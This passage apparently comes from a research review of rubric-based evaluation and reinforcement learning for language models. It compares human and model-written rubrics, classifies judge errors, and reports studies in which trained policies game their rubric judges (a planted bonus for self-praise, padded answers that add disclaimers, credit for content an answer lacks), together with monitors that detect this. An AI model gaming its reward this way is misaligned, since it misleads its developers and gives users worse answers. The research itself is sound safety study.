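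The generator's instructions may be partly responsible. The main prompt in RubricBench describes the model as a specialist in instruction-following and includes an instruction to isolate every constraint in the request, but none to consider whether the request is possible, clear or safe. Different instructions might produce better rubrics, but the current instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 also got only about a third of the safety pairs right with no rubric.

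### Recall and "hallucination"

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's criteria directly with the human ones. Recall is the share of human criteria that at least one of the model's criteria matches. The "hallucination rate" is the share of the model's criteria that match no human criterion. Suppose a human rubric has five criteria and a model's has ten, and three of the ten each match a different human criterion. Recall is then 3/5, or 60%, and the hallucination rate is 7/10, or 70%.

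A language model decided which criteria matched, with instructions to match two only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Human experts agreed with its decisions 79% of the time on a sample of 200 criteria. Five generation methods had recall between 26% and 54% and hallucination rates between 54% and 76%.

Low recall is a concern because the human criteria help judges pick the better answer. The hallucination rate is harder to interpret because it counts every criterion absent from the human list, including sensible ones that the annotators left out. It also penalizes long lists. When the human rubric has five criteria, a rubric of 15, about the average for one of the methods, will almost always have a high rate.

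Another measurement in the same paper suggests that far fewer criteria are irrelevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was, from 1 (invented or irrelevant) to 5. It gave a 1 to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones.

Measures of overlap also depend heavily on what counts as a match. Dhole and Agichtein scored the similarity of criteria from 0 to 1 and calculated a hallucination rate for rubrics that Qwen3-14B wrote from the prompt alone. The rate was 8.7% when a match required a similarity of 0.1 and 55.7% when it required 0.2. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) found that a combined measure of overlap fell from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when the matching model was given a stricter definition of a match.

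More overlap does not guarantee better verdicts, either. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) compares several generators on RubricBench. One produced rubrics with less overlap than those of a simpler method, but with higher accuracy. A criterion can help separate two answers even if no annotator thought of it.

### Judge errors with human rubrics

Even with the human rubric, the judges in RubricBench chose the wrong answer in 14.7% to 26.6% of pairs. Some of these errors may come from debatable labels, since human graders also got 8% wrong in the smaller test. Others come from how the judges applied the rubric, and Zhang and colleagues describe four kinds of these errors.

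In the first, the judge notices a failed requirement but doesn't act on it. One rubric required a complete replacement for a function that places planets in a game. The judge wrote that one answer failed this criterion, then chose that answer for its better explanation.

In the second, the judge changes the importance of criteria. One prompt asked for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. One answer was a screenplay about a fictional player, and the other was about a real player but used a college setting and the wrong format. The judge found that neither met the NFL requirement, then chose between them by counting how many items each answer passed.

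The third arises when both answers meet every criterion, as happened with some advice on hydration. The rubric has no rule for ties, so the judge added a criterion of its own. In the fourth, judges tend not to reject an answer that attempts an infeasible task. The example is again the SQL request, but the answers are described differently from before. One answer doesn't compile, and the other compiles but leaves the conversion as comments. The judge preferred the one that compiled.

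The judge in these tests read the whole rubric and named a winner. When training uses a weighted sum, code combines the judge's verdicts on each criterion, so the judge cannot mark a criterion as failed and then overlook it. But a sum would not fix the quarterback example, because it also lets several minor items outweigh an essential one. A model in training can also exploit the judge's mistakes on single criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training judge gave credit that stronger judges rejected.

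### Model and human rubrics in training

The ablation by Gunjal and colleagues is more favorable to model-written criteria. The table gives the trained policy's HealthBench score by who or what wrote the training rubrics.

| Author of the training rubrics | Saw reference answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 35.9% |
| Physicians | Not applicable | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.7% |
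| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | No | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | No | 32.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | No | 31.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | No | 31.1% |

In the paper's main comparison, the score for rubrics written without reference answers is 32.0%, slightly different from the 32.4% in the table.

Rubrics that o3-mini wrote with access to reference answers worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics. The test should have favored the physicians, because the scores came from physician-written criteria in the same style as their training rubrics. But o3-mini's 1.1-point lead is not evidence that its rubrics were better. Gunjal and colleagues give no margins of error, and another table in the same paper lists a score of 37.2% for what appears to be the same o3-mini setup.

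The same uncertainty applies to the ranking of generators. GPT-4o's rubrics did best among those written without references, only 0.6 points behind the physicians'. The Qwen models' rubrics did not improve steadily with model size, since the smallest model's did better than the middle one's. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a generator's instruction tuning and reasoning ability matter as well as its size.

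### How both results can hold

Reference answers explain part of the difference. In the ablation, o3-mini could turn an answer approved by clinicians into criteria, so some of the expertise in its rubrics was human, while the generators in RubricBench had only the prompt. Without references, rubrics written by models did worse than those written by humans in both studies.

But the annotators in RubricBench also worked from the prompt alone, so missing references cannot explain why people did so much better there. The gap between human and model rubrics was also much larger in RubricBench than in the ablation. In the ablation, the model's rubrics written without references beat a judge's plain rating by 8.1 points and physicians' rubrics beat it by 10.9, so the model's rubrics achieved about three quarters of the gain from the physicians' rubrics. In RubricBench, Gemini-3-Pro's own rubrics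 achieved about an eighth of the gain from the annotators' rubrics.

RubricBench's selection of pairs probably explains much of this, because it contains the pairs on which general criteria are most likely to mislead. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on pairs of approved and deliberately damaged answers. Rubrics written without references improved accuracy over a plain rating, though less than rubrics written with references. Such pairs are easier because judges can detect the damage using general criteria about safety warnings or completeness.

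*From Cases to Criteria* supports this explanation, because it applies one generation method to both kinds of data. Its best generator trailed human rubrics by 21.8 points on RubricBench but by only 4.1 on HealthBench. The gap on HealthBench was smaller partly because the physicians' rubrics there scored low themselves, ranking the good answer above the bad one only 56% of the time.

The studies also measure different outcomes. A single misplaced criterion can reverse the verdict on a pair, which RubricBench then counts as a complete failure. In training, the policy learns from many answers to thousands of prompts, so if a rubric wrongly requires a certain software library on one prompt, other prompts won't reinforce that requirement. Rubrics that miss the crucial point can still teach useful habits, such as mentioning warning signs. Errors that recur across prompts are more dangerous. For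 example, if a generator's rubrics never gave credit for clarifying questions, they would train the policy to guess.

The strength of the policy may matter as well. Skalnes and colleagues tested rubrics as targets for improvement by editing answers directly. They took answers to 105 HealthBench prompts from GPT-5.6-Terra and had that model make the smallest changes needed to meet every criterion in a generated rubric. They then checked the answers against the physicians' criteria and calculated

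Q = (expert criteria met after editing − expert criteria met before) / expert criteria failed before

If an answer met six of ten expert criteria before the edit and seven after it, Q would be 1/4. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each generated criteria from the prompt alone. Editing answers to meet Qwen's criteria did not improve their scores on the physicians' criteria, while editing them to meet Opus 5's produced a small but statistically significant improvement. When the researchers instead edited answers to fail the generated criteria, scores on the physicians' criteria dropped substantially.

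The generated rubrics were therefore much better at detecting a worse answer than at showing how to improve a good one. A 7-billion-parameter policy makes many obvious mistakes, so it can learn from criteria that a recent large model already meets. That may be why model-written rubrics did well in the ablation, and the result may not extend to stronger policies. The evidence is indirect, since Skalnes and colleagues edited answers rather than training a model.

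### Learning criteria from preferences

Sun and colleagues argue that generators write poor rubrics because they describe good answers in general instead of what separates two close candidates. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, learns criteria from about 36,600 pairs of answers with known preferences. A language model reads each pair and adds criteria that distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one to a shared bank. A small network then learns which criteria to select for a given prompt. Each criterion also has a learned weight.

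Training concentrates on pairs that the current criteria rank wrongly, or correctly but by a small margin. For each pair, a language model writes a new answer that seems plausible but is worse in some important way, and the system looks for criteria that would detect the flaw. After each round, the system removes criteria that are redundant or rarely useful.

For a new prompt, the network selects six criteria without seeing any answers. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, these criteria gave 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics the judge wrote itself. The largest gap with human rubrics was on safety, where the selected criteria gave 83.8% and human rubrics 92.5%.

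This is good evidence that models can write useful criteria when given information about which answers people prefer. It is weaker evidence that the criteria would work on other datasets, because the training pairs came from HelpSteer3, one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed examples whose text overlapped with the test, but the method could still have learned preferences specific to HelpSteer3's annotators.

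### Which faults do the most damage?

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, April 2026) classifies the faults in rubrics from five sources. Three experts read 85 rubrics in four batches, revising their list of faults after each batch until they found no new ones. The table shows how often each of the final eight faults occurred in a set of human- and model-written rubrics.

| Fault | Meaning | Human | Model |
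|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words such as "clear" without saying what counts | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one criterion | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | Calls for a factual check but gives no answer or procedure | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong thing or is stricter than the prompt | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | Omits something the prompt requires | 47.4% | 36.7% |
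| Redundant | Rewards the same thing more than once | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to answers of different quality | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | Gives top scores to answers padded with easy extras | 0.0% | 13.3% |

The model-written rubrics were more often vague, while the human-written ones were more often too strict or aimed at the wrong thing. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The two groups also came from different datasets, so some of the larger differences may be due to the tasks rather than to who wrote the rubrics.

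Qi and colleagues found that rubrics had slightly more faults when the judge disagreed with human preferences (3.66 on average) than when it agreed (3.15). The correlation was 0.162, so the number of faults accounted for less than 3% of the variation in agreement. They did not rank individual faults by their effect, so the most common faults may not be the ones that matter most.

A later version of *RIFT* inserted one kind of fault at a time into expert-written rubrics and had a five-member panel rate whether each criterion was essential. Scores run from −1 if no member thinks so to +1 if all do. On rubrics for workplace tasks, the average fell by 0.87 when criteria were made too rigid, by 0.80 when they were made hackable, and by 0.65 when they were aimed at the wrong objective. On rubrics for technical tasks, the largest of the three drops was 0.61, for hackable criteria. These figures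 only measure how the panel judged the criteria. The paper leaves comparing policies trained on clean and damaged rubrics to future work.

RubricBench's results suggest that misguided criteria may do more harm than missing ones. Two random criteria from a human rubric of five cover 40% of it, and with two such criteria Gemini-3-Flash picked the better answer 75.4% of the time. Rubrics generated with an OpenRubrics-style prompt covered slightly more of the human criteria, 47.5%, but with rubrics of this kind its accuracy was only 58.0%. Another possible explanation is that models recover the obvious human criteria, which both answers meet, and miss the decisive ones.

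Faulty weights may matter less, at least when the judge gives one overall score. In a separate ablation by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the labels that mark criteria as Essential, Important or Optional changed the policy's score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Faulty weights have a more direct effect in a weighted sum, where they determine how much each failed criterion lowers an answer's score.

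Automatic checks may not find the most harmful faults. Qi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for each fault and measured its agreement with the experts by F1, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.86 for subjective wording but 0 for hackable rubrics, although there were few hackable examples to find.

### How far should human rubrics be the standard?

The human rubrics in RubricBench are a well-supported standard for that test, because people who used them agreed with the preference labels 92% of the time. Many other studies assume expert rubrics are correct without such a check, and score generators by how closely their rubrics match the experts'.

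Experts make mistakes when they write rubrics. In the *RIFT* sample, nearly two thirds of the human rubrics had a criterion that was too strict or tested the wrong thing. The later version also examined the weights in 60 human rubrics and, for 48 of the rubrics, could compare them with the panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The weights correlated only weakly with those ratings (about 0.2 on average). In 10 of the 48 rubrics, the criteria that the panel rated less necessary tended to have higher weights.

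*FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports that the expert rubrics in one finance benchmark also list many facts that the query does not request. A generator that simply listed more facts agreed closely with those rubrics, partly because it copied this questionable practice.

Tkachenko and colleagues dealt with such problems by leaving out the chemistry tasks with flawed criteria and rejecting many other expert-written datasets after review. On three of their four benchmarks with expert rubrics, they also required at least ten criteria per rubric. Their comparisons therefore show how well generators match expert rubrics that passed a review, not expert rubrics in general. They also did not treat the physicians' answers in HealthBench as ideal, because those answers scored low on the physicians' own criteria. Those scores alone don't show whether the answers were incomplete or the criteria asked for too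 much.

Experts also disagree about what makes a criterion good. The three annotators for *RIFT* agreed least often on whether a rubric was misaligned or too rigid, where pairwise agreement was 80%. RubricBench does not show such disagreement because its senior reviewer removed criteria that lacked consensus. Zhang and colleagues report how reliably their model matched criteria, but not how similar the two annotators' original rubrics were.

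In the savings question, for example, the human rubric says an answer should avoid giving a specific figure based on a guessed rate. But an answer that only asks for the rate might help the user less than one that also calculates an example at 3% and clearly labels the rate as an assumption. Another expert could reasonably have written a rubric that allowed the example.

Researchers disagree about whether a rubric's author should see model answers before writing the criteria. RubricBench hid the answers to prevent bias. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), experts first read several model answers and restate what the user wants and why. The paper gives the example of a user who writes "improve my Spanish". A rubric based on a literal reading of this request could reward lists of beginner vocabulary, but a user who already speaks some Spanish would need something else. Reading answers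 can reveal such misunderstandings, but it can also make the criteria too specific to the faults in those answers.

People can also revise rubrics drafted by a model. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compares human-revised rubrics with model-written versions on 200 training examples. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, which the paper attributes to reviewers correcting criteria that were too permissive or too vague. That strictness is probably an improvement in safety, where model-written rubrics tend to reward compliance. But excessive strictness was one of the most common faults of human rubrics in the *RIFT* sample, so a stricter revision still needs testing against answers of known quality.

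## Can a model raise its rubric score without giving better answers?

Yes, in two ways. The judge can mistakenly give a policy credit for criteria that its answers don't meet. The policy can also meet more of the criteria while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 paper by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, measures the two problems separately. The researchers look for judging errors by having stronger judges grade the same answers with the same rubrics, then look for gaps in the rubrics by having the stronger judges evaluate answers without them.

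### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the trained model's answers every 25 training steps. The panel used the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

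The main measure is the exploitation rate. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it at one checkpoint after rejecting it at the previous one. Then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members reject the first, two reject the second, and all three accept the third. Only the first counts as an error, because one panel member accepted the second, so the rate is 5/10, or 50%.

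With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when trained on medicine with the weak judge.

These figures describe only new credit, not the whole score. By the panel's grading, the 7-billion-parameter medical policy still improved under the weak judge, from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, before slipping to 0.36 by step 450. The exploitation rate can also rise without any new exploitation, because once real improvements run out, the judge's ordinary errors make up more of the remaining new credit.

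HealthBench scores are better evidence that answers got worse. Under the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found larger declines with Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers every 20 steps. On the hard HealthBench prompts, GPT-4o-mini's score for the largest policy rose to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, Claude's score for the largest policy fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Claude's scores for all three policies fell late in training on both sets of questions.

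Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that is merely stricter would give lower scores throughout, but strictness alone could not make its scores fall while the other judge's scores rise. This rules out a fixed bias as the explanation but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out errors that change with the policy. For example, the scores Claude gives would also fall if it undervalued a style that the policy was gradually adopting.

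### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit but no judge on the panel did. GPT-5.4 described the structure of each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into categories. The table applies these categories to the bicarbonate question.

| Error | Share of cases | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer recommends 150 mEq without saying over how many hours |
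| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends a partial dose and gets credit for explaining why |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer calls the blood values abnormal and gets credit for saying that −40 means severe acidosis |

The most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was marking a criterion as met when the answer contained only one of two required elements. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits in checking answers against rubrics rather than the quirks of one model. The wording of the criteria probably contributes too, because the most common error can't occur when a criterion has only one requirement. Many of the model-written rubrics that Qi and colleagues examined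 had criteria with more than one.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) directly tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion asked for, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. Assuming that GPT-5.5's deletions were complete, removing the required content reduced the rate of credit by only 11 to 25 percentage points more than removing generic statements did.

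In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it full credit.

Crediting a single answer for content it doesn't contain can reverse the GRPO update for that answer. Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.5, so training makes the first answer more probable. If 0.2 of that answer's reward was for content it doesn't contain, its correct reward is 0.4 and the correct average is 0.45, so training should have made it less probable.

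### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows all the judge's biases in advance or when the policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, an environment with a bias they chose themselves. An ordinary judge scores each answer against its rubric from 0 to 1, and a second judge adds 0.5 if it finds a particular irrelevant feature. The policy trains on the sum, but the researchers track the two parts separately, so they can see when it starts to exploit the bias.

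In one experiment, researchers planted four biases in the reward, one at a time: for particular words, for polite closing remarks, for praise of the answer within the answer, and for a three-part structure. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias twice, once on health questions from HealthBench and once on instruction-following prompts from the VerInstruct dataset. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the favored feature, and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell.

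| Planted bias | Task | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite closing | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part structure | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was less common in successful ones. Policies took longest to exploit self-praise, which had the lowest ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with them, but when it rarely does, the policy has to discover it separately. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, though the pattern held when the researchers repeated two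 of the settings with larger and smaller bonuses.

The policy never exploited the bias in the other two runs, which involved polite closings on instruction-following prompts and the three-part structure on health questions. Wang and colleagues think both features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover them in time. Exploitation was also slower, once it began, when the feature was difficult to produce. The three-part structure spread more slowly than the other features, and Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the others.

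Exploiting the judge reduced the benefit of training and sometimes reversed it. Without a planted bias, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. It rose to 44.4 with the bonus for particular words and to 43.2 with the bonus for polite closings, so a policy can exploit its judge and still improve slightly.

CHERRL shows that a policy can find a judge's hidden preference from the reward alone. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because a bonus of 0.5 for one clear feature is stronger and simpler than most real biases. But self-praise arose naturally in at least one case, the policy that He and colleagues trained at Meta.

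### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward the worse answer. On 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

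| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters against 2,100. Across the four runs, using the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the drop in the overall rating by more than half in each field, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

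In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, early models sometimes wrote overviews instead of answers. These cases are harder to classify. If the checklist for a cover letter requires the text to cover the applicant's experience, an overview of the letter arguably does, and the checklist is at fault. If the checklist requires a finished letter, a judge that accepts an overview has made a mistake. Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking, but they did not have a stronger judge regrade the answers, which could have shown whether the checklist or the original judge was at fault.

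### Rewards for including, few for avoiding

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics give too much weight to what an answer includes and too little to what it avoids. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of their medical prompts. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented requirement, carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it might mislead, ramble or overstate.

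During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. Criteria that require a specific factual statement carried about half the weight, and the share met rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

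Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but there was no correlation with the proportion of claims that were false (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims. The researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, so they cannot say whether the imbalance caused the decline.

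Experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggest a cause. The researchers edited the untrained Qwen3-4B model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the weighted-sum reward changed, on a scale of 100. Naming a rubric item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, and adding an unnecessary, risky test changed it by 0.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by 1.1, so the effects of the deletion and the added test are too small to distinguish from noise. A policy trained on this reward can gain a lot by mentioning more things and lose almost nothing by leaving out the decision the user needs. After training, one policy answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

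*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum rather than to missing criteria, because other aggregation rules recovered a third or more of the lost quality without changing the criteria's wording. Length alone was not the cause, since halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but only raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 27.1. Adding a single criterion for a direct and suitable answer, while keeping the weighted sum, raised that score to 34.2, about as much as grouping the original criteria did. Each figure is an average over three training runs, so there is some experimental support for both explanations, the weighted sum and missing criteria.

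### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble the ones it writes when it can see the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
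2. Calculate the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the policy assigns to each answer with the rubric in view.
3. Calculate it again for the same answer with only the user's prompt in view.
4. Subtract the figure in step 2 from the figure in step 3, and average the results.

If an answer averages −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, its gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write without the rubric more as it would when given the rubric. When the gap stops closing, the developer stops training and keeps the checkpoint with the gap closest to zero.

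The method assumes that a model that can see the rubric will write answers that score well on it, and the panel's grades support this. In the medical run with the weak judge, those answers averaged 0.81, while the policy's answers written without the rubric never exceeded 0.38. Even before training, the model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, then stalled or widened while the training reward kept rising. In the medical runs with the weak judge, choosing by the gap gave the same best checkpoint as the panel's score for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, but a checkpoint 75 steps too early for the largest policy. The practical benefit was modest. Choosing a checkpoint by training reward lost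 0.45 to 1.81 points on the panel's 100-point scale, while choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13.

The signal cannot detect what a rubric leaves out, because its target answers were written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until almost the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

Training logs can also reveal exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards from their six successful CHERRL runs, but not the separate scores. By comparing early and late answers, the agent located the start of exploitation in every run, with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined samples from each step in isolation missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

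### How reliable are the stronger judges?

The panel is also made up of models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured agreement as an F1 score out of 100.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
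| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

The strong training judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the 15% to 21% of that judge's new credits that it rejected. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, because it agreed less with the experts and its exploitation rate rose over time. But the experts graded answers from GPT-4 models, not from policies trained to satisfy a judge, so the panel could be less accurate on the trained policies' answers.

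Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one policy per setting, so their margins of error cover the choice of test prompts but not chance differences between training runs. This is a minor concern for the results on errors in judging, because the pattern recurred at three model sizes and in other experiments. For instance, Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with two judges, and in both runs the training reward rose while the score from a separate panel of three models fell.

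The preference for the original model is less certain, because the judges without rubrics still had instructions that amount to a generic rubric and favor that model's short answers. The instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness. The judges also had to count false claims and score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one.

The effect was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the same trained policy's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and judges without the rubrics preferred the original on 57% of the 718 prompts with a clear result. The policy's answers lengthened less on these prompts, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters, which may explain part of the difference.

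Judges without rubrics can also contradict each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers from the untrained model with answers from policies trained on a weighted sum. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
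| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Medicine was the only field in which both judges preferred the untrained model. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained one, so rubric training doesn't make answers worse in every field. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the completeness of the trained model's answers as worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose those answers in 262 of 300 pairs, but when asked separately, it rated at most 1% of the answers it had preferred as free of repetition and unhelpful material. Neither this paper nor that of Mahmoud and colleagues had people compare the trained and untrained models' answers, so it is unclear which judge is closer to what users want.

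## Can rubrics be repaired before or during training?

Rubrics can be partly repaired. Developers can revise a rubric before training, add criteria while the policy trains, or keep the criteria and change how they count towards the reward. Each approach has improved trained models in at least one experiment. Two studies tracked answer quality through long training runs. In both, the remedy delayed or reduced the decline in quality late in training but did not prevent it.

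### Comparing very good answers

A rubric can separate bad answers from good ones and still give all the good ones the same score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that scoring errors among the best answers do the most harm. In the formula behind DPO, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, this policy draws 63% of its answers from the top tenth by reward and less than 1% from the bottom half, so mistakes in ranking poor answers have little effect.

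Their method starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt. In each round, the method scores a pool of answers from strong models, takes the two highest-scoring answers, and has GPT-4.1 revise the rubric to distinguish them.

One prompt describes a girl with pain near the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and each scores 18 out of 20. The revised rubric adds a criterion for urgent imaging, among other changes, and the answers then score 25 and 22 out of 27. The lower-scoring answer explains how an infection could spread through the veins to cause the clot, but no new criterion rewards this. The method does not check whether the answer that now scores higher is better.

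Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts with several versions of the rubrics. GPT-4.1, which did not see any rubric, then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

| Training rubric | Preferred over Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| Revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6 |
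| Revised with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Revised with four pairs from a pool of 16 models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later. The rubrics were still weak at comparing two good answers, where their agreement with GPT-4.1 rose only from 40.3% to 47.9%, counting ties as errors.

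### Attacking the rubric

Comparing good answers doesn't reveal bad answers that get full marks. RubricArmor, the method that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, propose, searches for such answers before training:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the answer's defect.
2. The judge grades the answer. If it gets full marks, another model, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
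3. A repair model makes the smallest revision that would catch the defect.
4. RubricArmor keeps the revision only if the same answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer model approves the change.

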